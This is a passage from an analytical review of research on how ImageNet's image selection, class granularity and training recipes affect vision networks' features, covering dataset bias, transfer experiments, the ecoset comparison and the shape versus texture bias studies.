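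Wrong labels could explain some of the drop, since nobody checked LAIONet's labels by hand. Shirali and Hardt tried to rule this out by having CLIP classify both sets of images, and its accuracy differed by only 2%. This suggests that wrong labels weren't a major cause, but CLIP had also helped choose LAIONet's images, which may have given it an advantage on them.

### Why looking at the pictures narrows them

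Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that ImageNet's workers saw the pictures before deciding which to keep. Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let x be a picture, y its class, and S = 1 the event that someone selects it. Then

p(x | y, S = 1) = p(x | y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | y).

The left side is how common a picture is in the finished class, and p(x | y) is how common it is among all pictures of that class. The remaining fraction is the picture's chance of selection divided by the average chance for its class. A short caption such as "our whippet" contains very little information about how the photograph looks, so if selection depends only on the caption, every picture of a whippet has roughly the same chance of being selected. The fraction is then close to 1, and the selected pictures resemble whippet pictures in general.

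Workers are more likely to accept a photograph of an obvious whippet than one of a half-hidden whippet. Suppose half of all whippet photographs are clear portraits, which workers accept 90% of the time, and the rest are awkward shots, which they accept 30% of the time. The finished class will then be 75% portraits, even though every label is correct. Requiring several workers to agree makes the imbalance worse.

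Shirali and Hardt tested this explanation in several ways. One test used three new versions of ImageNet's test set, which Recht and colleagues had built in 2019. On average, 73% of workers had agreed that a picture belonged to its class in the loosest version, and 93% in the strictest. The strictest version had the most uniform classes and was closest to ImageNet. The loosest was about as varied as LAIONet, and most networks lost a similar amount of accuracy on it as on LAIONet.

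In another experiment, they selected LAION images by also requiring the picture itself to resemble the class's name and definition, again according to CLIP. They relaxed the caption requirement to keep the number of images the same. As they made the picture requirement stricter, the classes became steadily more uniform, and eventually more uniform than ImageNet's. Finally, they took the original captions that other researchers had recovered for about a third of ImageNet's training images, and found the LAION image with the most similar caption for each. The resulting images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes, so the captions alone do not explain ImageNet's uniformity.

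The experiment on LAION is the strongest evidence, because the source stays the same and only the selection rule changes. It shows that selecting images by their visual content can narrow a class, but CLIP may select different images than ImageNet's workers did. The search engines may also have used visual information, in which case some of the narrowing happened before any worker saw a picture. Visual content also partly determined which images were in LAIONet, since LAION's makers had used CLIP to discard images that matched their text poorly.

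### Telling collections apart

An older way to look for peculiarities in a dataset is to train a program to tell which dataset a picture came from. If the datasets were fair samples of the visual world, the program should do no better than chance. Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 and called it "Name That Dataset". Their program used simple measurements of each image, such as the directions of its edges, and picked the correct dataset out of 12 much more often than chance. They attributed its success to differences in content, photographic style and the framing of objects.

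Liu and He repeated the test in 2024 with modern networks and three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network named the right collection for 84.7% of images, compared with 33% for guessing and an average of 45.4% for 20 experts. The network could still tell the collections apart after Liu and He altered the colours or added noise, so they argued that it was using more than low-level traces.

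Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected that a network trained to identify which of three collections a picture came from was mostly detecting image size. The collections differ in typical resolution, and resizing a picture to the network's input size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the task, reaching 84% to 87% accuracy, and then showed them meaningless computer-generated textures. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, the collection where that size is common. When the researchers first shrank all the real pictures to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged them, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. Networks trained only on the difference between each picture and a resized copy of it scored 88% to 89%, higher than those trained on the pictures themselves.

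Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed a test that doesn't train on collection labels. They computed features with DINOv2, a self-supervised network, and sorted the pictures into three clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the three collections for 47% of the pictures. The correctly matched pictures pointed to real differences in subject, with more people and interiors in CC, more products in DataComp and more outdoor scenes in YFCC.

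The textures show convincingly that resolution can drive the older test's results, but the 47% probably understates how much the collections differ in content. Clustering picks up the largest differences among pictures, such as those between people and landscapes, so two collections that contain both in different proportions may not form separate clusters. Saleknia and Sabokrou also tested only web collections, so their results don't show how distinctive ImageNet is. The comparison with LAIONet is more informative about that because it holds the classes fixed and measures a specific property of the pictures.

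### From the data to the network

Flaws in a dataset do not necessarily produce flaws in a network trained on it. Most of the audits examined validation images, but networks learn from training images, and the two can differ, as they do for canoes and kayaks. Some flaws may also affect only the names of classes. A network trained on a "black-footed ferret" class that mostly contains pets can still learn good features for ferrets, but a researcher who finds a unit that responds to the class could mistake it for a detector of an endangered species.

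Beyer and colleagues retrained networks on cleaner labels. They split the training images into ten parts and predicted the labels of each part with a large network trained on the other nine. They then removed the images whose labels disagreed with the predictions, about 10% of the total. The cleaner labels raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the original validation labels from 76.0% to 76.4% in a standard training run of 90 passes through the data. They raised it from 75.9% to 77.4% in a run of 900 passes, which gives a network more opportunity to memorize mistakes. The bad labels therefore did some harm, but not much in an ordinary run. Accuracy is a coarse measure of that harm, however, because a network can score the same while relying on different parts of the picture.

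## Experiments that change the classes used in training

Researchers have tested how ImageNet's class list affects a network's features by retraining networks on only some of the classes, on merged or split classes, and on other image collections. They usually judge the features by how well they transfer to another task, but some have compared them with human judgements or brain activity.

### Natural and man-made halves

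The earliest of these experiments used AlexNet, the eight-layer convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly divided ImageNet's classes into two halves, A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 images each. They trained a network on A, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough for both halves.

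Freezing layers can itself reduce accuracy, so Yosinski and colleagues also copied and froze layers from a network trained on B, then retrained the rest on B. This control lost accuracy when the boundary between frozen and retrained layers was in the middle of the network, even though the classes had not changed. They concluded that neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and that the upper layers cannot always relearn this adaptation when trained alone.

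Transferring the first two layers from A to B caused almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly when the third layer was also transferred, and fell further with the fourth to seventh. Most of the loss in the middle layers came from separating layers that had adapted to each other, and features specialised in A's classes became the main cause only in the sixth and seventh layers.

A random split leaves similar classes on both sides. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, from the Siamese to the snow leopard, and each half gets six or seven of them on average. For a harder test, the team put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other. They used WordNet to assign most classes and assigned the last 68 by hand, counting pizza as man-made and strawberries as natural. With seven layers frozen, accuracy was 25 points below that of a network trained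 directly on the target half, compared with 8 points for the random split. Features learned from the other half were still much better than random filters, which brought accuracy close to chance once three layers used them.

The later layers therefore depend heavily on what the training set contained. But the split removed both the animal photographs and their labels, so it cannot show which of the two mattered.

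Yosinski and colleagues also let the copied layers continue learning on the new classes. When the classes were split into halves at random, these networks were on average 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained only on the target half. Longer training explains little of this gain, because control networks that trained for just as long on one half gained almost nothing. Training on the first set of classes still affected accuracy after 450,000 further training steps.

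### Fewer images, fewer classes, coarser classes

By 2016, some people credited ImageNet's success in pretraining to its size, and others to its many classes or the need to tell similar classes apart. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) tested these ideas by pretraining AlexNet on altered versions of ImageNet, then fine-tuning it on three tasks: finding objects of 20 kinds in photographs from the PASCAL collection, recognizing people's actions in other PASCAL photographs, and sorting photographs from the SUN collection into 397 kinds of scene. The score for finding objects is mean average precision (mAP), which reaches 100 if the network finds every object without false alarms.

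| Pretraining | Objects (mAP) | Scenes (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 1,000 classes, half the images of each | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 500 classes, all their images | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| 127 broad classes, all images | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| 771 classes, none of them in PASCAL | 57.8 | not reported |
| None (random starting weights) | 41.3 | 35.7 |

The row with 127 classes shows the effect of the class list most clearly, because the photographs stayed the same. Huh and colleagues made these broader classes by cutting the WordNet hierarchy at a fixed distance from its root. Sixty-five were already on ImageNet's list, and each of the others merged several ImageNet classes. Pretraining on the 127 classes kept about 84% of ImageNet pretraining's gain over random starting weights for objects and 79% for scenes.

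Milder merging had even less effect. The team merged classes that shared a parent in WordNet, which gave lists of 918, 753 and 486 classes. With 486 classes, the network lost 1.7 mAP on objects and 0.8 points on scenes but gained 0.6 mAP on actions. Networks trained with 918 or 753 classes scored higher on both actions and scenes than the network trained with the full list. The scene scores came from single runs, so small gains there could be due to chance.

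The list of 771 classes excluded everything covered by PASCAL's 20 object classes. Those include dogs, cats and birds, so the exclusion must have removed most of the breeds. Yet the object detection score fell by only 0.5 mAP, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs on the full set. A network can evidently become good at detecting dogs without pretraining on ImageNet's dogs, provided that fine-tuning includes some.

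Huh and colleagues also tested whether the network trained on 127 classes could still distinguish the original ones. For a given picture, they found the pictures with the most similar features and checked whether these had the same fine label. Accuracy on classes absent from the coarse list was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on the fine labels. Some of the nearest neighbours of a giant schnauzer were other giant schnauzers, although the network was never given a label for the breed. This matches the earlier finding that merged classes in CIFAR-10 stay partly separate. The theorem on granularity predicts very weak breed features under broad labels, and these results suggest that it exaggerates the effect.

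Adding classes helped only when they resembled the target classes, as poodles resemble huskies. The team divided ImageNet into 522 classes of mostly inanimate things and 478 classes of mostly living things. A network trained on one group alone classified that group better than a network trained on all 1,000 classes, with its last layer then retrained for that group. When the team split the classes at random instead, the extra classes did help.

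Huh and colleagues cautioned that AlexNet may have been too limited to benefit from more classes, and that PASCAL and SUN may resemble ImageNet too closely to be a demanding test. They also suggested that less fine-tuning, or none, might reveal differences their method hid.

### Every level of the larger collection

Later experiments with a newer network produced different results. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) pretrained a transformer called ViT-B/16 on the 12.7 million training images of ImageNet-21k. They began with the finest labels, then replaced each label with its ancestor one or more steps up the WordNet hierarchy and pretrained again. To adapt the network to the target task, ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they either fine-tuned all of it or froze the features and trained only a new last layer.

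| Classes in pretraining | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy with frozen features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| 5,995 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
| 2,281 | 80.3 | 75.7 |
| 519 | 77.5 | 69.0 |
| 160 | 75.5 | 63.7 |
| 38 | 72.8 | 57.4 |

Accuracy fell at every step towards coarser labels. The same design trained on ImageNet alone reaches 77.9%, so pretraining with 519 classes did not help, even though it used about ten times as many images.

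Using ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the target favours pretraining on the finest labels, because those classes come from the larger collection and the network has already been trained on much of the task. Hong and colleagues therefore also tested a very broad target, deciding whether a picture shows a living thing. Pretraining on that two-way question gave an error of 7.9%, compared with 6.6% for pretraining on the finest labels. Fine labels thus helped even when the target required no fine distinctions, and Hong and colleagues later gave a theoretical argument for this benefit. The gain was modest, though, and the computation required limited the team to one pretraining run per level.

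ImageNet has no finer human labels, so the team made some by sorting the pictures within each class into two, four or eight clusters according to their CLIP embeddings. This gave lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 classes. A ResNet-50 pretrained on these lists and fine-tuned on the original classes had an error of 23.4% to 23.8%, compared with 23.3% after the same amount of training on the original labels. Random splits worked about as well as splits by similarity, so the network gained nothing from the content of the new labels.

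Hong and colleagues attribute this failure to a shortage of images, since splitting a class of about 1,300 images into eight clusters leaves only 160 for each. That may explain the result with 8,000 classes. It seems less likely to explain the result with 2,000, which still have about 640 images each, because the finest labels of ImageNet-21k worked best and average only 583.

How the classes are split probably matters too. The team ran a similar experiment on 500,000 iNaturalist photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, arranged by biological classification. The task was to sort them into 11 broad groups. Pretraining a ResNet-34 on 1,103 biological classes lowered the error from 5.25% to 4.79%, with only about 450 images per class. Pretraining on clusters made with CLIP inside the 11 groups never brought it below 5.14%. Biologists' categories apparently lead a network to learn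 more useful features than automatic clusters do, perhaps because clusters can form around backgrounds or poses.

### How far the results conflict

Huh's and Hong's results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In Huh's experiments, cutting the number of classes from 1,000 to 127 lowered AlexNet's score by 2.8 mAP on objects and 3.5 points on scenes. In Hong's, cutting it from 519 to 160 lowered the transformer's score by 2.0 points after fine-tuning, and the full cut from 2,281 to 160 lowered it by 4.7. These scales are not strictly comparable, but Huh and Hong disagree partly about whether a loss of about three points is small.

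The target tasks explain another part. On PASCAL, a network has to find a dog of any breed, whereas on ImageNet it has to identify which of 120 breeds the dog is. Features for ear shape and coat pattern matter far more for distinguishing breeds. The same contrast appears in Huh's results, where accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes depended much more on the number of pretraining classes than the transfer scores did.

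Fine-tuning also hides some of the harm from training on coarser classes. Hong's transformer scored 24 points lower with the coarsest class list than with the finest when its features were frozen, but only 10 points lower when the whole network was fine-tuned. Huh and colleagues fine-tuned in all three of their tasks, so their transfer scores measure how good a starting point the features were for further training. People who explain an ImageNet network usually study its features as they are, so the frozen results are more relevant to them.

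The size and design of the network could also matter. AlexNet classifies about 57% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly, and a network that weak may lack the capacity to learn features that separate rare subclasses. This remains a guess because neither team trained both networks on the same lists of classes.

Dividing a fixed number of images into very fine classes leaves fewer images in each, which can make training less effective. Using 250,000 images in total, Huh and colleagues compared 250 classes of 1,000 images with 1,000 classes of 250 images. Training on fewer classes gave better results for objects (54.8 against 52.5 mAP) but slightly worse results for scenes (45.7% against 46.7%). With about 500,000 images, the number of classes made hardly any difference for objects. More classes seem to help when there are enough images for each class and the target task needs the extra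 distinctions.

### Training on other collections

If ImageNet's class list favours dogs, a dataset with a different emphasis should produce features with different strengths. Cui, Song and colleagues tested this in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning* (2018) by comparing pretraining on ImageNet with pretraining on iNaturalist. The iNaturalist features were better for telling bird species apart, and the ImageNet features were better for dog breeds. This fits the class lists, because iNaturalist has many bird species, while all domestic dogs belong to a single species.

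The result for dogs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the usual test of dog breeds, Stanford Dogs, takes its photographs from ImageNet. This gives a network pretrained on ImageNet an advantage unrelated to general skill at recognizing dogs. The two collections also differ in both their photographs and their labels. Huh and colleagues made a similar comparison with Places, a collection of scenes. Pretraining on Places gave 53.8 mAP on PASCAL's objects, compared with 55.5 for ImageNet with 127 broad classes, so changing the collection lowered the score more than drastically coarsening the labels did.

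In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations in convolutional neural networks* (2021), Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan kept the images the same but changed how broad the labels were. Networks that first learned broad (superordinate) labels such as "mammal" or "vehicle", and then everyday (basic) labels such as "dog" or "van", coped best with changes such as blur and noise. They also best matched brain activity and people's judgements of similarity. Coarse labels can therefore improve features by one standard while making them worse for naming 1,000 fine classes.

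### The dispute over ecoset

Neuroscientists use vision networks as models of human sight, and ImageNet's class list, with 120 breeds of dog and no "man" or "woman", is an odd choice for that purpose. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) introduced ecoset as a replacement. They chose its 565 categories based on how often nouns appear in 51 million words of American film and television subtitles and how concrete people rate those nouns. Ecoset has more than 1.5 million images in everyday categories, including man, woman and child. Only 12.7% of the images also appear in ImageNet.

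The team trained AlexNet and vNet, a ten-layer network modelled on the human visual system, ten times on each dataset with different starting weights. They then compared the networks with brain scans through representational similarity analysis. For every pair of images i and j, this method calculates

d(i, j) = 1 − r(i, j),

where r(i, j) is the correlation between the responses to the two images. Doing this for a network and for a region of the brain gives two tables of dissimilarities. The closer the match between the tables, the more alike the network and the brain region are in which images they treat as similar.

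The later layers of networks trained on ecoset matched higher-level visual cortex better than those of networks trained on ImageNet in two sets of scans. One set covered five people who viewed 1,200 natural scenes, and the other covered 15 people who viewed 92 objects on a grey background. In the final layers, ecoset training raised the share of explainable variation that the networks accounted for. The gains were up to 13 percentage points for AlexNet and 17 for vNet on the scenes, and up to 12 and 9 points on the objects. In some earlier layers, ImageNet training gave the better match. The ecoset advantage persisted for vNet when Mehrer and colleagues trimmed both datasets to equal numbers of categories and images, so dataset size does not explain it. They call the improvement modest but consistent.

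Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about ecoset in a larger comparison of networks, *Human alignment of neural network representations*. They used 1.46 million human responses to an odd-one-out task, in which each participant saw pictures of three different things and chose the one least like the other two. A network's odd one out is the picture left over after pairing the two whose features have the highest cosine similarity. Guessing would agree with people a third of the time, and no network can exceed about 67% because people disagree among themselves.

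Muttenthaler and colleagues also replaced each feature vector x with Wx, where W is a matrix fitted to human choices about one group of objects, and tested the result on other objects. With this adjustment, AlexNet's choices matched people's 53.8% of the time after training on ImageNet and 51.3% after training on ecoset. The adjustment improved agreement less for ecoset networks than for ImageNet networks of the same design, and the researchers judged the ecoset networks less aligned with people overall.

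Mehrer's team also tested behaviour, using judgements from people who had arranged the 92 objects on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. The ecoset networks again did better, by about 6 or 7 points of explainable variation in the final layer. Because ecoset did better on both brain and behavioural data, the disagreement between the two teams must come at least partly from how they measured similarity and which pictures they used.

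Mehrer and colleagues deliberately avoided fitting because they wanted to know whether a network has the right features in the right proportions. A fitted matrix can change those proportions by strengthening useful features and suppressing the rest, so Muttenthaler's adjusted score depends more on whether the necessary information is present at all. Both findings could hold if ecoset gives features a more human-like balance while ImageNet's finer classes leave more information to recover, but neither paper tests that explanation.

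The studies also used different pictures. Mehrer's behavioural test had 92 objects, while the odd-one-out task drew on 1,854 object categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues confirmed their general findings with two further sets of human judgements, but one set used 118 photographs from ImageNet, which may favour networks trained on ImageNet.

Training settings can also affect scores about as much as the choice of dataset. Two versions of ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet but with different settings, scored 53.7% and 56.0% on the adjusted odd-one-out task, a difference about as large as the one between ecoset and ImageNet for AlexNet. Mehrer's repeated training runs are better evidence about the effect of the data, because only the dataset changed. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* gives another reason not to expect a large effect from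 switching datasets. It compares the ecoset and ImageNet versions of AlexNet on animals, ordinary objects and objects made to look like animals, and reports that their patterns of similarity were strikingly alike.

Both teams' results suggest that other training can give networks a more human-like representation of animals than ImageNet does. Mehrer and colleagues found that ecoset's advantage in matching the brain was largest for people and animals, although living things make up 39% of ImageNet's classes and only 19% of ecoset's. They suggest that learning everyday categories, rather than many fine subdivisions, may be responsible. In Muttenthaler's tests without the fitted matrix, networks trained on ImageNet did worst on one group of choices that depended on recognizing things as animals, while image-text models did well. Training a network to separate 120 dog breeds may make it represent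 dogs as too different from one another to match how people group them.

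## Tests of reliance on shape, texture and background

A network that correctly classifies a photograph of a cat may be using the animal's outline, its fur or the sofa behind it, since all of these usually go with the same label. Researchers can separate these cues by altering test pictures, either to make the cues conflict or to weaken one at a time.

### Cats with elephant skin

Some findings conflicted with many researchers' assumption that convolutional networks recognize objects mainly by shape. Networks could still classify pictures with scrambled shapes, but they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its surface texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested shape against texture by making pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

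The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. The textures came from 48 other pictures, typically close-ups of skin or fur for animals and groups of identical objects for items such as bottles. All four networks in the study classified all these source pictures correctly. Combining the shapes and textures gave 1,280 test pictures, including a cat with elephant skin.

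Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified each picture into one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the researchers converted each result to one of the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat". ResNet-50 gave the elephant-skinned cat a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

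The usual summary of this test is the shape bias. If S is the share of pictures for which a network names the shape's category, and T the share for which it names the texture's category, then

shape bias = S / (S + T).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 named the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. The formula excludes the other 39.9% of pictures, for which the network named neither.

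Shape bias can rise without a network recognizing shapes better. A ResNet-50 that first learned to detect how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one given ordinary training. It named the shape about as often as the ordinary network (14.2% against 13.5%), but named the texture much less often (29.8% against 48.2%).

The human score of 95.9% may partly reflect difficulty in recognizing the textures at a glance. Geirhos and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which they asked people to go by texture. According to Hermann and colleagues, people then named the right texture only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Style transfer also relies on the features of an ImageNet-trained network, so the test pictures are not independent of the networks under test.

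### Training on repainted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks use texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. To test this, they made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet picture is redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly remain, but the surface patterns no longer indicate the class.

Tests with BagNets showed that local detail is often enough to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures but is of little use on the repainted pictures in Stylized-ImageNet. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of a picture and ignore how the patches fit together. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, but one trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet reached only 10.0%.

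Further training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. The retrained network also transferred better to the other dataset. Its top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 82.6%, whereas a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet reached 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet.

Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet gave slightly better accuracy than ordinary training (76.7% against 76.1%). It also raised the score for detecting objects in PASCAL photographs from 70.7 to 75.1 mAP. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from ImageNet's training data and not from the network's design. The experiment shows that ResNet-50 can classify mainly by shape, but it doesn't show which part of ordinary ImageNet training biases the network towards texture.

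### Cropping, colour and noise

Hermann and colleagues first asked whether shape is harder for networks to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the correct answer. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from S's. Since the shape and the texture are both letters, they differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training.

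They then looked at the random crops used in standard ImageNet training, which may cover as little as 8% of a picture. A crop that small might show a patch of a dog's fur but none of its outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue. When they trained the networks on centre crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%.

Distorting the colours, blurring the pictures and adding noise during training had a similar effect, and the gains added up. In this table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

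| Training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Blur added | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Noise added | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Distortions applied to more of the pictures | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The final network classified by shape more often than by texture, though its training included no paintings. It correctly classified 30.5% of hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes, compared with 22.4% after standard training, but its accuracy on ImageNet itself was 5.5 points lower. Choosing among these training recipes by ImageNet accuracy would yield one of the more texture-biased networks.

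### Dataset, recipe or architecture

All the networks in the table learned from the same photographs and labels, yet their shape bias ranged from 19.5% to 62.2%, so ImageNet's content alone doesn't determine the bias. Hermann and colleagues consider the training data's statistics the most important factor, but they count cropping and distortion as changes to the data because these operations alter the network's input. Most engineers would call cropping and distortion part of the training recipe. Either way, ImageNet makes texture a sufficient cue, and the standard recipe makes it more reliable.

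Architecture also affects shape bias, but replacing convolution with attention, the main operation in transformers, did not increase it. A ResNet-50 that used attention had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the ordinary version's 23.2%. Convolutional designs differed more from one another, with 28.2% for AlexNet and 11.2% for VGG-16 under random cropping. Among 16 accurate networks trained with the same settings, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have more shape bias. The trade-off in the table therefore applies to changes in the training recipe within one architecture.

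ImageNet's class list could also encourage networks to rely on texture. Many dog breeds have similar outlines, so a network that must tell them apart may need to use the texture of their coats. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks on ImageNet's pictures without the labels. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that strongly distorts the training images, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But supervised training with SimCLR's distortions gave 40.4%, so the distortions explain the gain better than the lack of labels does.

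This suggests that the class list isn't the main cause, but the test didn't fully remove its influence. To get predictions from the self-supervised networks, the researchers had to train a final classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which reintroduced the breeds. Retraining without the breeds would have been a more direct test.

Part of the texture bias arises late in the network. A simple classifier could recover the shape category of a conflict picture from AlexNet's last convolutional layer 77.9% of the time, and the texture category 65.6% of the time. Shape was harder to recover from later layers. A researcher who inspects earlier layers could therefore find plenty of shape features in a network whose predictions mostly follow texture.

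### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject tests that make a network choose between conflicting shape and texture cues. A network may follow the more prominent cue in these tests even if it depends on the other in ordinary pictures. The tests also leave out colour, and the style transfer used to make the test pictures is hard to apply to subjects such as flowers or satellite images.

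They also have three complaints about the pictures and procedure. Many of the "textures" contain colours and pieces of outline, so a network that follows them may not be using texture. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture's class takes up more of the picture than the shape's class. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

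Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a grid of 9 squares and shuffling them. They did the same with 36 squares to disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories. The people answered by clicking on written category names. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

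| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

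Disrupting local shape hurt the ResNet-50 with basic training by far the most, while reducing texture lowered its accuracy by about a fifth. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same design kept more than twice as much accuracy, and CLIP's results were closest to people's. Not all newer networks did better. EfficientNet kept only 24.0%, although its training also used another 300 million images.

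Some of the improvement may come from training on similarly altered pictures. Modern training recipes often blank out or replace parts of pictures, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles shuffling squares.

### Local shape and texture

The comparison between texture and local shape depends on how much of each cue the alterations remove. Burgert and colleagues measured this on a scale where the original picture scores 1. The smoothing filter left texture at 0.52 and shape at 0.80, while shuffling 36 squares left texture intact and cut shape to 0.18. The experiment therefore compares removing about half of the texture with removing about four-fifths of the shape. Ranking the cues fairly would require alterations of equal strength. A network might lose far more accuracy if a filter could remove nearly all texture without harming shape.

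Shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet. To test their effect, the team drew these edges over unshuffled pictures. The edges caused a good part of the drop in the basic ResNet-50's score, but shuffling lowered it much further. With a grid of 16 squares, the score fell to 0.81 with the edges alone and to 0.55 with shuffling. With 64 squares, it fell to 0.54 and 0.07.

The two papers also use the word "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. They mainly contrasted local patterns with an object's overall shape. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of each small part as shape. An elephant's wrinkles or a leopard's spots could count as either texture or shape.

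Much of the original finding still holds in the new terms. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the nine-square shuffle broke up the object's outline, so it could largely classify images without overall shape. It was also far more sensitive than people to small-scale disturbances. The claim that it prefers surface texture among small-scale cues is weaker, because the conflict pictures mixed texture with pieces of shape. BagNets offer some support for it, since a 9-by-9-pixel patch has little room for a part such as an ear or a wheel.

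The number of classes may also matter. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy after texture reduction, compared with about 80% in the test with 16 broad categories. Telling a Chesapeake Bay retriever from other retrievers plausibly takes more surface detail than telling a dog from a car, and that breed was among the classes most sensitive to the loss of texture. But a ResNet-50 already classified most of the 800 pictures in the smaller test with great confidence, which could also explain the difference. In the 1,000-class test, the network kept on average only 24% of its accuracy after disruption of local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of those classes, with exceptions such as zebra, corn and stone wall.

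### Textures in unaltered photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, defend the texture account. They ran 362,880 computer-generated texture images, of 56 types such as "striped" and "waffled", through ImageNet-trained networks and recorded the predicted classes. ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of these images with close to 100% confidence, for instance labelling a waffled pattern a waffle iron, which shows that texture alone can produce a confident prediction.

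The researchers identified the texture in each real photograph by comparing the network's class probabilities for that photograph with those it typically gave for each type of texture, and picking the closest match. They then found the most common texture in each ImageNet class. Networks were up to about 66 percentage points more accurate on photographs with their class's most common texture than on other photographs.

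Hoak and colleagues also examined ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that other researchers had collected because networks confidently misclassify them. In more than 90% of these photographs, the texture they identified did not match the usual one for the correct class. They concluded that texture bias explains the mistakes.

This result is hard to interpret because the method infers a photograph's texture from the network's own answer. If a network mistakes a lizard on a fence for a honeycomb, its probabilities will resemble those it gives to honeycomb-like textures, so the method will assign the photograph such a texture whatever caused the mistake. For the same reason, correct answers will tend to match the usual texture of their class. The method therefore partly creates the link it measures between texture and accuracy, especially on ImageNet-A, where nearly all the answers are wrong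 by design.

Ten graduate students gave the method some independent support. They chose among four textures for each photograph and agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The study shows that texture can be enough for a prediction. It gives much weaker evidence that predictions on ordinary photographs require texture, because it never changes a photograph's texture while keeping the rest the same, which Burgert and colleagues attempt in their experiments.

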